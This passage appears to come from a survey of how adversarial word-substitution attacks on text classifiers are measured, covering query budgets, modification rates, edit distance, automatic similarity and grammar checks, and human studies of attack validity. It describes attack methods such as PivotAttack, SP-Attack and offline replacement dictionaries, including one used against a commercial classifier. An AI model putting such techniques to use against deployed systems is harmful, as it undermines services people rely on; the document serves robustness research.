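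Yoo and colleagues plotted attack success rates for budgets of up to 20,000 queries on Yelp and 3,000 on MR and SNLI. *Target Model Agnostic Adversarial Attacks with Query Budgets on Language Understanding Models* (2021) later argued for limiting the number of queries to make attacks more realistic.

In experiments on Yelp and MR, the best search method depended on the query budget. Searches that rank words before replacing them did well within a few queries, but plain greedy search and beam search overtook them at larger budgets. The genetic algorithm and the particle swarm performed worse. Ranking words by deleting each one in turn uses queries before the first replacement, so replacing words in random order worked better at the smallest budgets.

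SNLI texts, by contrast, are so short that ranking the words often isn't worth the queries. In the table above, plain greedy search against BERT on SNLI averaged seven queries and succeeded 19.8% of the time, while ranking by deletion took 22 queries and succeeded 18.5% of the time.

Attacks can differ widely in how many adversarial examples they find within a realistic query budget. Maheshwary and colleagues attacked 500 texts and counted the adversarial examples found within budgets of up to 2,500 queries. At a budget of 1,000 on IMDB, their attack found at least 200 more than the best of the older attacks. With no such limit, the success rates against BERT were nearly the same, at 96.4% for their attack and 97.5% for PWWS. PWWS needed 1,584 queries on average, so a budget of 1,000 would have cut off many of its searches.

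*PivotAttack*, published in March 2026, reports its main results at fixed query budgets instead of giving an average query count. The attack uses only the classifier's predicted labels. It searches for a "pivot set", a small group of words that keeps the label the same when the other words are randomly altered. In the phrase "shaping one great character interaction throughline", keeping "great" alone wasn't enough to preserve the label, but keeping both "great" and "character" was. The attack then replaces the words in the pivot set with synonyms.

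It finds these words with few queries by using a bandit algorithm, which spends most of its trials on the options that could still be chosen. This stage can use up to 80% of the budget. With a budget of 100 queries, it can use up to 80 to choose the words, which leaves at least 20 to replace them.

The main comparison allows 100 queries per text. PivotAttack succeeds on 47.5% of MR texts against BERT but only 9.7% of Yelp texts. Against a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, the figures are 32.1% and 3.9%. The Yelp test reviews average 133 words, so the attack had less than one query per word on average, and its low success rates there don't show that the classifiers are secure. Maheshwary and colleagues report that PWWS succeeded on 93.8% of Yelp reviews against BERT with about 1,014 queries on average, although PWWS also uses confidence scores and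 different synonyms.

The paper also tests budgets of 50, 100, 150, 200, 300 and 500 queries on MR and SST-2, a similar set of short texts from film reviews. PivotAttack outperforms the other label-only attacks throughout, and on MR its lead against the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 grows with the budget. According to the paper, this is because more trials let the attack choose its pivot set more accurately. But the attack permits a larger share of changed words when it has more queries left, so a bigger budget can also enlarge the search space.

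Because PivotAttack plans around its query budget, its success rate at 50 queries has to be measured in a separate run with that budget. In a 500-query run, the attack would still be choosing words at a point where, with a budget of 50, it would already be replacing them. The particle swarm attack has the same problem, and Yu and colleagues adjusted its population size when they tested it on small budgets. For a simple greedy attack, one long run is enough to plot the whole curve of success rate against query budget.

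Two of the paper's smaller experiments are harder to interpret because the paper doesn't name the target classifier in one of them. With 100 queries against an LSTM, success rates were 16.8% on Yelp and 50.6% on MR. With 300 queries against the unnamed classifier, they were 15.2% and 49.8%. These lower rates would be odd if the target was also the LSTM, since more queries should not reduce success. If it was BERT, success rose from 9.7% and 47.5% at 100 queries, as one would expect.

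The 300-query experiment also tests a step that abandons texts that look too hard to attack. Removing the step lowered the success rate on Yelp to 13.8%, and the paper attributes the drop to wasted queries. But if each text has its own budget, queries saved on one text can't be used on another. The budget may have been pooled across texts, abandoned texts may have been left out of the success rate's denominator, or the difference may be due to chance.

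### Work done before the first query

An attacker can also reduce the query count by doing much of the work in advance, as Maheshwary and colleagues do on a modest scale. They use a separate model, trained on a different dataset from the target classifier's, to estimate which words matter, so the attack doesn't have to query the target after deleting each word. The attack then groups similar altered texts and submits only one from each group. Queries to the separate model can fairly be left out of the count, because the attacker can run it privately as often as necessary.

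Yu and colleagues go much further. They first use PWWS to attack up to 10,000 texts from the training set and record which replacements it makes. Each pair of words gets a score:

score = how often PWWS made the replacement × the average fall in confidence it caused

The first factor is the number of times PWWS replaced the word with that synonym, divided by the number of times the word appeared. The attack keeps separate scores for positive and negative texts, since replacing "good" helps only when attacking positive ones.

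The "query-free" version replaces a quarter of the words in a new text with their highest-scoring synonyms, without querying the classifier. Against BERT, it succeeded on 98.7% of IMDB reviews and 68.3% of MR texts. The guided version replaces one word at a time, checks the label after each replacement and tries further swaps if necessary. On IMDB, it succeeded on 99.9% of reviews with an average of 28 queries, compared with 4,681 for PWWS.

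In those tests, however, the scores came from attacks on the same classifier that the finished attack later targeted. If PWWS needed as many queries on the training texts as on the test texts, preparing for IMDB took about 47 million queries. The guided attack saves about 4,650 queries per review, so it would have to attack roughly 10,000 reviews to save as many queries as the preparation used.

The query count is less misleading when the preparation uses a different model. On MR, Yu and colleagues used scores from one classifier to alter texts without any queries, then gave those texts to another classifier. Between 44.7% and 57.5% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the pair of models. These rates are well below the 68.3% to 84.6% for attacks on the classifier used in preparation, but high for attacks that don't query their target.

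They also attacked Amazon's commercial sentiment classifier using scores from three of their own models. A guided attack succeeded on 96% of 50 texts (Wilson interval about 87% to 99%). The sample is small, but the result shows that offline preparation can work against a deployed system.

Enhos and colleagues similarly use a modified TextFooler to build a dictionary of effective replacements for common words in film reviews, then apply the highest-scoring ones. Their attack reaches a 99.7% success rate with an average of 27.49 queries, about 30% fewer than the most efficient earlier attack they tested. The average excludes the queries used to build the dictionary, which in this version come from attacks on the target classifier itself.

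The paper gives two descriptions of the size of that preparation, and they are hard to reconcile. One passage mentions about 250,000 scored word pairs. Another describes 100 successful attacks on each of 100 reviews for each of 200 words, or two million successes. The finished attack saves about 79 queries per review compared with TextFooler. Even if each pair or success took only one query, the attack would have to run on about 3,200 reviews by the first description, or 25,000 by the second, to save as many queries as the preparation used.

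The same paper better tests what the method could do against an unfamiliar system. With a dictionary built on a similar model, the attack succeeded on 97.7% of reviews with an average of 31 queries, so an attacker who has a good substitute could avoid most of the hidden queries. The similarity matters because Enhos and colleagues found that the best replacements differed between BERT and two older types of classifier.

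### Does a higher count mean a more robust classifier?

A classifier may be more robust if an attack needs more queries to fool it, and there is some evidence for this. When Maheshwary and colleagues retrained BERT on data that included adversarial examples, its accuracy under attack rose and their attack needed more queries. They also report that, on IMDB, TextFooler needed 1,130 queries against BERT and 544 against an LSTM, and succeeded slightly less often against BERT.

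But averages over successes can easily make the more robust classifier look weaker. Suppose the numbers for attacks A and B describe one attack on two classifiers. The attack fools the first classifier on 50 texts at 50 queries each and on 30 more at 500 each, for an average of 219. It fools the second only on the 50 easy texts, for an average of 50. The second classifier is more robust, yet its average is less than a quarter of the first's. Likewise, a defence that protects only the texts that are hardest to attack would lower the average and so appear to fail.

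Yoo and colleagues' results include a mild case of this. One version of the greedy search ranks words using the classifier's gradients. On Yelp, with synonyms from the HowNet dictionary, it fooled the LSTM on 90.0% of texts and BERT on 77.6%, but it needed 215 queries for the LSTM and 189 for BERT. With the other two sources of synonyms, it also fooled the LSTM more often and needed slightly more queries to do so.

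For some attacks, the query count hardly depends on the classifier. PWWS tries the synonyms of every word before deciding which to replace, so its count depends mostly on the length of the text and the number of synonyms. In Yu and colleagues' tests on IMDB, it averaged 4,681 queries against BERT and 4,680 against ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, although it succeeded on every review against BERT and on only 86.2% against ALBERT. Comparing counts across datasets is even more misleading. On MR, PWWS needed only 398 queries against BERT and succeeded 88.9% of the time, so BERT was less robust on IMDB even though the attack took nearly 12 times as many queries there.

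A fairer comparison is to run the same attack on both classifiers, using the same texts, and plot success rate against query budget. If one classifier's curve is lower at every budget, it is more robust to that attack. If the curves cross, which classifier is more robust depends on how many queries the attacker can make. But a low curve may only mean that the attack is inefficient. With four queries per text, PWWS fooled BERT on none of the MR texts that Yu and colleagues tried, while their guided attack, which used scores prepared in advance, fooled it on 71.6%.

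## Modification rate

Yu and colleagues' query-free attack needs no answers from the classifier, but it replaces a quarter of the words in every text. The modification rate measures how much of the original an attack changes. Li, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Searching for an Effective Defender*, define it for a text of L words as

modification rate = number of positions where the words differ / L

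The number of differing positions is called the Hamming distance. For the attack on the invented film review, the formula gives 2/12, or 16.7%.

Papers usually treat a lower rate as better. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), for example, interprets a lower rate as a sign that the edits are less noticeable and distort the meaning less. But the formula only counts changed words, so replacing "superb" with "dreadful" would add as much to the rate as replacing it with "wondrous".

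Papers also differ in what they divide by. *TextHoaxer* (Ye, Miao and colleagues, 2022) divides the number of changed words by the number of words in the original text, while *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides by the number in the altered text. The results are the same if every change swaps one word for one other word. *RL-ATTACK* and *PivotAttack* count tokens instead of words. In most current language models, a token can be a whole word or part of one, so replacing a single rare word might change several tokens.

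### When the words no longer line up

Comparing texts position by position works only if they have the same number of words. Adding "rather" before "thin" in the invented review moves every later word along by one, so the formula compares "but" with "thin", "the" with "but", and so on. It then counts most of the review as modified, even though only one word was added.

Edit distance avoids this. Also called Levenshtein distance, it is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Write d(i, j) for the distance between the first i words of the original and the first j words of the altered text. It is the smallest of three numbers:

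- d(i − 1, j) + 1, which deletes word i of the original
- d(i, j − 1) + 1, which inserts word j of the altered text
- d(i − 1, j − 1) + c, where c is 0 if the two words are the same and 1 if one replaces the other

The calculation starts from d(i, 0) = i and d(0, j) = j, because reducing i words to an empty text takes i deletions and building j words from an empty text takes j insertions. The table shows both measures for the review, with percentages based on its original 12 words. The position count treats a word as a difference if the other text has no word at that position.

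| Change to the review | Positions that differ | Word edits |
|---|---|---|
| "superb" becomes "wondrous" | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| "superb" becomes "suprb" | 1 (8.3%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| "quietly" disappears | 2 (16.7%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| "rather" appears before "thin" | 10 (83.3%) | 1 (8.3%) |
| The whole becomes "Superb, quietly moving acting lifts a thin plot" | 12 (100%) | 11 (91.7%) |

Edit distance accounts for insertions and deletions, but counting whole words still exaggerates misspellings. Misspelling "superb" as "suprb" changes one word in 12 (8.3%) but only one character in 61 (1.6%). An attack that hides an invisible character in every word has a word-level modification rate of 100%, although a reader sees no change. Counting character edits makes more sense for attacks on spelling.

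Neither measure handles paraphrase well. The rewritten review in the last row takes six of its eight words from the original, but in a different order, so it needs almost as many edits as an unrelated sentence would. *Breaking the Reviewer* (2025), which tests attacks on language models that review scientific papers, reports a rate of over 130% for StyleAdv, which rewrites whole sentences, and 13.6% for BERT-Attack, which swaps words. The paper compares only the sentences that changed, so the 13.6% is not a share of the whole text. A rate can exceed 100% if it counts edits and the new sentence is longer than the original. For example, turning three words into seven different ones takes seven edits, or 233% of the original length. Dividing by the length of the longer text would keep the rate at or below 100%.

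TextFlint, a toolkit for testing language models, uses a related measure. It takes the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that appear in both texts in the same order, and divides its length by the length of the sentence. The result depends on which sentence's length is used. Inserting "rather" leaves all 12 original words in order, so dividing by the original length gives 12/12, which does not reflect the change, while dividing by the new length gives 12/13.

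### Caps and measured rates

Researchers can set a maximum modification rate before an attack or measure the rate afterwards. A maximum shrinks the search space and can lower the success rate. Li and colleagues set maximums of 30% on AG News and 10% on IMDB because most attacks have no limit and sometimes change every word in a text.

A cap also affects the measured rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on one text by changing 5% of the words and on another by changing 25%, for an average of 15%. Under a cap of 10%, the attack on the second text fails and the average falls to 5%, although the attack has not become subtler. The rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper also gives the cap.

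Rounding can let an attack change a larger share of a text than the cap states. TextAttack's *max words perturbed* constraint multiplies the permitted percentage by the length of the shorter text and rounds up to a whole number of words. A 10% cap on the 12-word review gives 1.2 words, which rounds up to two, or 16.7%. On a five-word text, the same cap allows one word, or 20%. The rounding makes little difference on long texts.

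### The effect of length

Three changed words are 15% of a 20-word review but only 1.4% of a 215-word one. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (2025), a paper on detecting machine-generated text, gives the general limits for an attack that may change at most Z tokens in a text of T tokens. A successful attack changes at least one token, so its modification rate lies between 1/T and Z/T. If Z is eight, the rate is 5% to 40% for a 20-token text and 0.5% to 3.7% for a 215-token text.

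Results from Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, show how much this matters in practice. Like many label-only attacks, LBA starts with random replacements. It then tries other synonyms at the changed positions, favouring positions where changes have flipped the label before. Guo and colleagues compared it with six other attacks on 500 random texts from each of four datasets. They gave each dataset three query budgets, based on the average number of queries TextFooler needs there, so longer texts got more. MR had budgets of 50, 100 and 150 queries, AG News 100, 200 and 300, Yelp 200, 400 and 600, and IMDB 400, 700 and 1,000. Here are LBA's results against BERT at the largest budgets:

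| Dataset | Average length in words | Modification rate | Approximate words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 20 | 12.1% | 2.4 |
| AG News | 43 | 12.7% | 5.5 |
| Yelp | 152 | 6.6% | 10.0 |
| IMDB | 215 | 3.7% | 7.9 |

The last column multiplies the modification rate by the average review length, which gives only a rough estimate of the number of words changed because the two may be related. The attack changed a much smaller share of the words in Yelp reviews than in MR reviews, but about four times as many words per review. A reader who might notice any odd word has more chances to do so in a Yelp review, so the lower percentage doesn't mean the changes are subtler.

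Papers can even report different average lengths for the same dataset. *Single Word Change is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2024) lists the average length of MR as 32 words, not 20. Three changed words would then be 9.4% of an average review instead of 15%.

### How often one word is enough

Xu and colleagues found that many adversarial examples from three existing attacks on BERT changed only one word. One of these attacks, CLARE, uses a language model to propose changes.

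| Attack | AG News: success rate | AG News: one-word share of successes | MR: success rate | MR: one-word share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2% | 17.0% | 72.4% | 49.2% |
| BAE | 19.3% | 35.8% | 41.3% | 66.6% |
| CLARE | 84.4% | 38.6% | 90.0% | 66.2% |

The one-word shares alone don't show how often an attack succeeds by changing a single word. On MR, BAE and CLARE have nearly the same share, about two-thirds of their successful attacks. Multiplying by the success rates shows that CLARE fooled BERT with a single word on about 60% of the reviews it attacked, and BAE on about 28%. BAE's share is high partly because it fails on many texts that would need more changes.

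Xu and colleagues then measured how much damage each word in BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 can do. A word's "flip capability" is

texts the word can flip / texts the classifier labels correctly

A word can flip a text if substituting it for at least one of the existing words changes the classifier's label. Trying every word in every position took 197 hours on one GPU for AG News and 115 for MR. On MR, 95% of the words in the vocabulary could each flip at least 12.4% of the texts, and the most powerful 0.1% could flip up to 49.4%. These percentages include replacements that change the meaning, such as "dreadful" for "superb", after which the new label may well be right.

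The attack built on this measure, SP-Attack, does check similarity and fluency. It tries the 50 most powerful words in different positions and picks the best version that changes the label. With a one-word change, it succeeded on 82.7% of AG News texts and 93.5% of MR texts. TextFooler succeeded on about 11% and 36% with one word, but it can only use synonyms. SP-Attack also needs access to the model's gradients to find the powerful words. Xu and colleagues suggest that an insider could compute the list and leak it to people without that access.

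They also propose a robustness score, the share of all pairs of a text and a word in which the word can't change the classifier's prediction for the text. BERT scores 90.9% on AG News, which sounds much safer than an attack success rate of 82.7% because the score averages over the whole vocabulary, while an attacker needs only one word that works.

### Averages over successes

A failed attack produces no adversarial example, so modification rates normally cover only successful attacks. An attack that succeeds on harder texts can therefore look worse, as it can when query counts are averaged over successes. In Guo and colleagues' results for BERT on AG News, TextFooler shows this pattern, while LeapAttack, a label-only attack, shows the opposite trend.

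| Query budget | TextFooler: success rate | TextFooler: modification rate | LeapAttack: success rate | LeapAttack: modification rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16.1% | 6.27% | 78.0% | 31.76% |
| 200 | 36.2% | 10.21% | 86.0% | 18.91% |
| 300 | 55.9% | 14.38% | 87.7% | 15.84% |

TextFooler starts from the original text and changes one word at a time. With a budget of 100 queries, ranking the words of an average news item can take about 40, and each replacement can take dozens more, so the attack mostly succeeds on texts that need only a few changes. A larger budget doesn't change the results on those texts, because the attack stops as soon as the label changes. The extra queries let it succeed on texts that need more changes, which raises the average modification rate.

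The table contains enough information to estimate how much more the harder texts needed. If the first 16.1% of texts kept their rate of 6.27%, the texts that TextFooler solved only with the second 100 queries had an average rate of

(36.23 × 10.21 − 16.10 × 6.27) / (36.23 − 16.10) ≈ 13.4%

The same calculation gives 22.0% for texts that needed the third 100 queries. In a 43-word news item, the three rates amount to roughly three, six and nine changed words. TextFooler's modification rate did not rise on any individual text.

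LeapAttack's modification rate instead falls as its query budget grows. Its random start produces a heavily altered text, which it uses the remaining queries to repair, and a larger budget allows more repairs. The selection effect is probably still present, since LeapAttack also succeeds on more texts with a larger budget. But its success rate rises by only ten points, and the repairs outweigh any effect of the added texts.

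HQA-Attack similarly starts with random word changes and then reduces them. It restores the original word that brings the text closest to its original meaning while keeping the classifier's label wrong, and repeats this until it can restore no more words. It then looks for closer synonyms for the words that still differ. In tests against WordCNN, an older type of neural network, the random start changed 31% to 43% of the words, depending on the dataset, and the finished attack changed 3% to 11%.

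TextFooler has a lower modification rate than LeapAttack at every budget in the table. With 100 queries, its rate is also lower than LBA's 14.30%, but it fooled BERT on only 16.1% of the texts, compared with 78.0% for LBA. Guo and colleagues therefore leave an attack out of the quality comparison if its success rate is more than 20% below that of the other attacks. This excludes TextFooler at all three budgets on AG News.

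The rule removes the worst comparisons, but the cut-off is arbitrary. On Yelp with 600 queries, TextFooler succeeds on 80.1% of texts and the label-only attacks on 99.6%, so TextFooler just qualifies. Its modification rate of 8.31% still leaves out a fifth of the texts that the others attacked successfully. LBA's rate is lower anyway, at 6.59%, so the conclusion probably holds.

Harder texts raise the average modification rate if they need many word changes, but can lower it if they only need many queries. Against an LSTM on Yelp, TextFooler's success rate rises from 43.7% to 85.7% to 96.8% as the query budget grows, while its modification rate falls from 6.27% to 5.63% to 5.31%. Length may be the reason, because TextFooler can use most of a 200-query budget just ranking the words of a long review. If the reviews that require larger budgets are mostly long, a few changed words make up a smaller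 share of each.

Selection can also hide differences between classifiers. With 200 queries per Yelp review, LBA succeeded on 97.1% of texts against BERT and changed 8.2% of the words. Against a model that Guo and colleagues label GPT-4o, it succeeded on 50.7% and changed 22.3%. The version name they list is that of a smaller text-to-speech model, so it is unclear exactly what they tested. LBA needed far more changes against this model even though it succeeded on only about half as many texts, presumably the easier ones. If it had succeeded on the rest, the gap in modification rates would probably be wider.

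### More informative reports

An attack that changes five words on average may change five in every text, or one in half of the texts and nine in the other half. The second attack leaves half of its texts almost unchanged, which may be enough for an attacker with many texts. Reporting the whole distribution shows this difference. Guo and colleagues plot the share of adversarial examples at or below each modification rate. LBA's curve rises faster than those of the other label-only attacks on all four datasets.

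That curve still covers only successes. This is harmless in Guo and colleagues' comparison of label-only attacks, because the attacks all choose their random start the same way and have the same success rate. Ye and colleagues went further and gave every attack, including TextFooler, the same altered text to start from. All the attacks then succeed on the same texts, so their rates are comparable. But TextFooler normally starts from the original text and uses confidence scores. Ye and colleagues gave it only labels, so its rate of 19.0% against BERT on AG News is weak evidence of how it performs under normal conditions.

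Another option is to let each attack run as designed and compare modification rates only on the texts that every attack succeeded on. This removes the selection effect, but one weak attack can shrink the comparison to a small set of easy texts. On AG News, including TextFooler with 100 queries would leave at most 16.1% of the attacked texts.

It is usually better to plot success rate against the permitted modification rate:

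success rate within r = texts solved with a modification rate of at most r / texts attacked

The denominator includes failed attacks, as it does with query budgets, so an attack can't improve its score by skipping hard texts. *PivotAttack* reports that, against one of its targets on MR, PivotAttack succeeded on 51.5% of texts with an average modification rate of 6.0%, while LimeAttack succeeded on 48.8% with a rate of 5.1%. PivotAttack may have changed more words in the same texts, or it may have solved a few extra texts that needed many changes. If it otherwise matched LimeAttack exactly, the extra 2.7% of texts would need an average rate of about 22% to explain the difference. Plotting a curve for each attack would show whether that happened.

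Li and colleagues ran five attacks on AG News and IMDB with different caps on the modification rate and plotted accuracy under attack against the cap, which gives the same kind of curve, inverted. Sorting the results of a single uncapped run takes less computation, but it may underestimate what an attack could do with fewer changes. An attack that stops at its first success might change four words when a different choice would have needed only two, and without a cap nothing makes it keep searching.

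## Whether a counted success is a real one

An attack program counts a success whenever the classifier's label changes and the altered text passes the automatic checks, even if the original label is no longer right. In an example from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), TextFooler altered a review that praised "a story powerful enough to leave the screen sizzling with intrigue". It replaced "powerful" with "pompous" and "intrigue" with "plots", and BERT's label changed from positive to negative. Many readers would also call the altered review negative, because "pompous" isn't praise, but the attack still counts as a success.

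A successful attack is valid if human readers judge that the altered text keeps its original label and meaning. Jin and colleagues say that TextFooler preserves meaning, grammar and the labels people assign. Later studies asked more people, whose answers were mostly less favourable.

### What the automatic checks miss

Attacks commonly check the similarity of the swapped words, the similarity of the whole sentences, grammar and fluency.

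Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, tested the word-vector check on AG News items that TextFooler had altered. For each changed word, they used the WordNet dictionary to list different kinds of replacement. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "recommend" could be replaced with "commend", a synonym in the right sense; "urge", a synonym in another sense; or "recommends", a different form of the same word.

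They then measured how well a similarity threshold separates right-sense synonyms from each other kind of replacement, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The threshold scored 0.98 against antonyms, because the method that produces these vectors pushes antonyms apart. But it scored only 0.63 against synonyms in the wrong sense and 0.43 against other forms of the same word. A stricter threshold therefore favours other forms of the same word, such as "recommends", which usually break the grammar.

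Sentence encoders can rate sentences with opposite meanings as similar. Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022), in *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, report that the Universal Sentence Encoder gives "This movie is so good" and "This movie is so bad" a similarity of 0.90. They attribute this to training encoders to predict context, since opposites appear in similar contexts. When Chiang and Lee replaced up to ten words per news item with random common words, the average similarity stayed at roughly 0.8 or higher. Attacks often use similarity thresholds of about 0.85 or lower.

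The success rate also depends on how an attack applies the sentence check. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues made TextFooler compare each version of a text with the original instead of the previous version, without changing the thresholds. Its success rate against BERT fell from 85.0% to 25.0% on AG News and from 90.5% to 49.2% on Yelp. With no sentence check, the rates were 88.8% and 91.4%, so the check as originally applied prevented few successes.

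To check grammar, researchers often use LanguageTool, an open-source proofreading program. Chiang and Lee took 1,039 news items in which it found no errors and put an average of 4.37 verbs per item into the wrong form. LanguageTool then found only 0.97 errors per item. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) reports that LanguageTool found errors in 17.7% of adversarial examples, while human readers said 40.6% contained errors the original didn't have.

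Fluency checks usually rely on perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. For a text of n words, it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × sum of ln p(word | earlier words))

If a language model gives every word a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity is 100. A rare but accurate word raises perplexity, while replacing "good" with "bad" hardly changes it. Perplexity also depends on the kind of text. In Guo and colleagues' results for LBA against BERT at the largest query budgets, adversarial examples have an average perplexity of 278 on AG News and 88 on IMDB. This doesn't mean that the IMDB film reviews keep their meaning better.

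### A stricter version of TextFooler

Morris and colleagues asked people to judge whether successful attacks preserved the meaning of the original text. They collected successful attacks by TextFooler on BERT and by an older genetic-algorithm attack on an LSTM, then drew 100 adversarial examples at random for each combination of attack and dataset. Ten crowdworkers compared each example with its original, with the differences highlighted, and rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether the changes preserved the meaning.

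Morris and colleagues asked raters whether the meaning was preserved, not whether the two texts were similar, because people tend to call texts "similar" if they share most of their words. TextFooler's texts averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70, both below the proposed minimum of 4, which corresponds to "agree". On average, only about five of the ten raters chose the most popular answer.

In another test, crowdworkers saw original and altered MR reviews mixed together and guessed which ones a computer had changed. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They marked 57% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the originals as altered.

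Morris and colleagues then built TFAdjusted, a version of TextFooler with stricter checks. They used human ratings of word pairs to raise the minimum word similarity from TextFooler's 0.5 to 0.9. For sentence similarity, they generated texts at five thresholds from 0.95 to 0.99 and chose 0.98, where raters agreed on average that the meaning was preserved. This threshold is for a BERT-based encoder, so it isn't directly comparable with TextFooler's, which is for the Universal Sentence Encoder. TFAdjusted also rejects any text in which LanguageTool finds new errors.

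The table shows the results against BERT, including what happened when Morris and colleagues removed one check at a time.

| | IMDB | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, TextFooler | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 |
| Meaning rating, TFAdjusted | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 |
| Success rate, TextFooler | 85.0% | 93.2% | 86.6% |
| Success rate, TFAdjusted | 13.9% | 5.3% | 10.6% |
| TFAdjusted without the grammar check | 15.0% | 5.8% | 11.6% |
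| TFAdjusted without the sentence check | 45.0% | 22.9% | 28.7% |
| TFAdjusted without the word check | 87.1% | 74.6% | 52.9% |

The word check reduced TFAdjusted's success rate the most. Without it, TFAdjusted succeeded on IMDB slightly more often than the original TextFooler, even with the strict sentence and grammar checks still in place. The grammar check made almost no difference to the success rate on any of the three datasets.

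The fall in attack success rate from 86.6% to 10.6% on MR doesn't show that all the lost successes were invalid. Hauser and colleagues object that TFAdjusted's thresholds also reject many swaps that people would accept. Some of TFAdjusted's own successes may be invalid too, since an average rating of 4.18 can include some low ratings. Someone has to judge the texts from TextFooler's successful attacks to learn how many are valid.

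### How many successes readers accept

Hauser and colleagues estimate that only 1% to 4% of successful attacks are valid. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG News items and on Yelp reviews of fewer than 80 words. Crowdworkers saw 100 word swaps from each attack, each in an 11-word fragment, and rated from 1 to 7 their agreement that the swap preserved the fragment's meaning. The estimate treats a swap as valid if its average rating is at least 5, or "somewhat agree". About 24% of TextFooler's swaps met this standard, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's. BERT-Attack and BAE use a language model to propose words that suit the context, so their low scores show that a word can fit a sentence and still change its meaning.

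Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues count a text as valid only if every swap in it is. If a share v of swaps is valid and the swaps are independent, then

share of valid successes = sum over i of p(i) × vⁱ

where p(i) is the share of successful attacks that change exactly i words. For TextFooler, with v = 0.24, a text with one swap has a 24% chance of being valid. With two swaps the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Averaged over the actual numbers of swaps, the estimate is about 4% for TextFooler and 1% for BAE.

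Hauser and colleagues think these figures are too high, because people who see several odd changes together will probably judge them more harshly. But the independence assumption could also make the figures too low. Suppose every text has three swaps, and the swaps are all good in 24% of texts and all bad in the rest. Then 24% of texts are valid, not the 1.4% that independence implies. The standard is also strict, since one clumsy swap makes a text invalid even if it is still obviously a positive review.

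The raters were not always reliable. In a trial run, many of them agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserved the meaning. Hauser and colleagues then added clearer instructions and rejected workers who gave strange answers to test questions.

Dyrmishi and colleagues asked 378 adults to label reviews of up to 50 words as positive or negative. Some of the reviews had been altered, each by one of nine word-level attacks. Each participant labelled five altered and five unaltered reviews, without seeing the original version of any altered one. Their answers matched the original label for 71.9% of altered reviews and 88.8% of unaltered ones.

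The figure for TextFooler was 85.9%, which is not significantly different from the result for unaltered texts. For BAE and CLARE it was 55.4%, not much better than guessing.

The paper concludes that readers would put 28.1% of adversarial examples in a different class, but these readers also mislabelled 11.2% of the unaltered texts. Suppose that an attack either preserves or reverses a text's true label, and that readers make mistakes equally often on altered and unaltered texts. The reversed share r then satisfies

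0.719 = 0.888 × (1 − r) + 0.112 × r

which gives r ≈ 22%. If the attacks instead made some texts so confusing that readers had to guess, 0.5 takes the place of 0.112 and the affected share is about 44%. The labels alone can't distinguish these two explanations.

Participants suspected computer alteration in 60.3% of the adversarial examples and 21.4% of the originals. Texts with more changed words were more suspicious and less clear, but they were no more likely to lose their original label. The modification rate is therefore a poor guide to whether a success is valid.

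The paper is probably also mistaken in saying that readers were more suspicious of texts without grammar errors. The questionnaire asked whether the text respected grammar rules, so "yes" meant that it had no errors. If the paper's table lists the answers to this question, readers suspected 73.0% of the ungrammatical texts and 44.6% of the grammatical ones, as one would expect. This reading would also explain why CLARE appears to have the most errors when readers see its texts alone but to introduce the fewest when they also see the originals.

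Four studies have now put TextFooler's texts or word swaps in front of human readers:

| Study | What readers saw | What they judged | Result for TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | Original and altered text | Preserved meaning, 1 to 5 | Average 3.28 |
| Hauser and colleagues | One swap in an 11-word fragment | Preserved meaning, 1 to 7 | 24% of swaps valid, or about 4% of texts |
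| Herel and colleagues | Original and altered text | Similar meaning, 1 to 4 | 43% of successes valid on MR, 8% on Yelp |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Altered text alone | Positive or negative | 85.9% keep the original label |

These results conflict less than they seem to, because an attack can leave a review positive while removing much of its meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues also asked about meaning, and TextFooler's texts averaged 2.47 on a scale where 2 means that the text "somehow" preserves the original meaning and 3 means that it "almost" does.

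The same distinction helps in interpreting Chiang and Lee's most striking result, which involved no human raters. They found that of 26,600 words PWWS replaced in AG News items, only 20.2% were replaced with synonyms in the right sense, while 75.4% were replaced with synonyms in the wrong sense. But a program, which can make mistakes, identified the sense of each original word. Some WordNet senses are also so close that a synonym in the wrong sense barely changes the meaning. In Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey, readers gave the original label to 74.8% of PWWS's texts, although those texts were reviews, not news.

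### The valid success rate

If readers judge a sample of the successful attacks, a researcher can correct the attack success rate:

valid success rate = attack success rate × share of successes judged valid

DeepWordBug succeeded on 128 of the 157 film reviews it attacked in TextAttack's example run, a success rate of 81.5%. Suppose readers accept 80 of those 128 texts as valid, or 62.5%. Multiplying the two rates gives a valid success rate of 51% (80/157). If the 48 rejected texts count as failed attacks, accuracy under attack rises from 14.5% (29/200) to 38.5% (77/200).

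Herel and colleagues call this metric the "real attack success rate". They used TextFooler to attack RoBERTa classifiers on four datasets, and for each dataset five annotators rated 100 adversarial examples for similarity of meaning. An example counted as valid if its average score was at least 2.5 out of 4, a lower bar than Morris and colleagues' "agree". They also replaced the Universal Sentence Encoder with their own encoder, SPE, which combines seven classifiers trained on labelled data.

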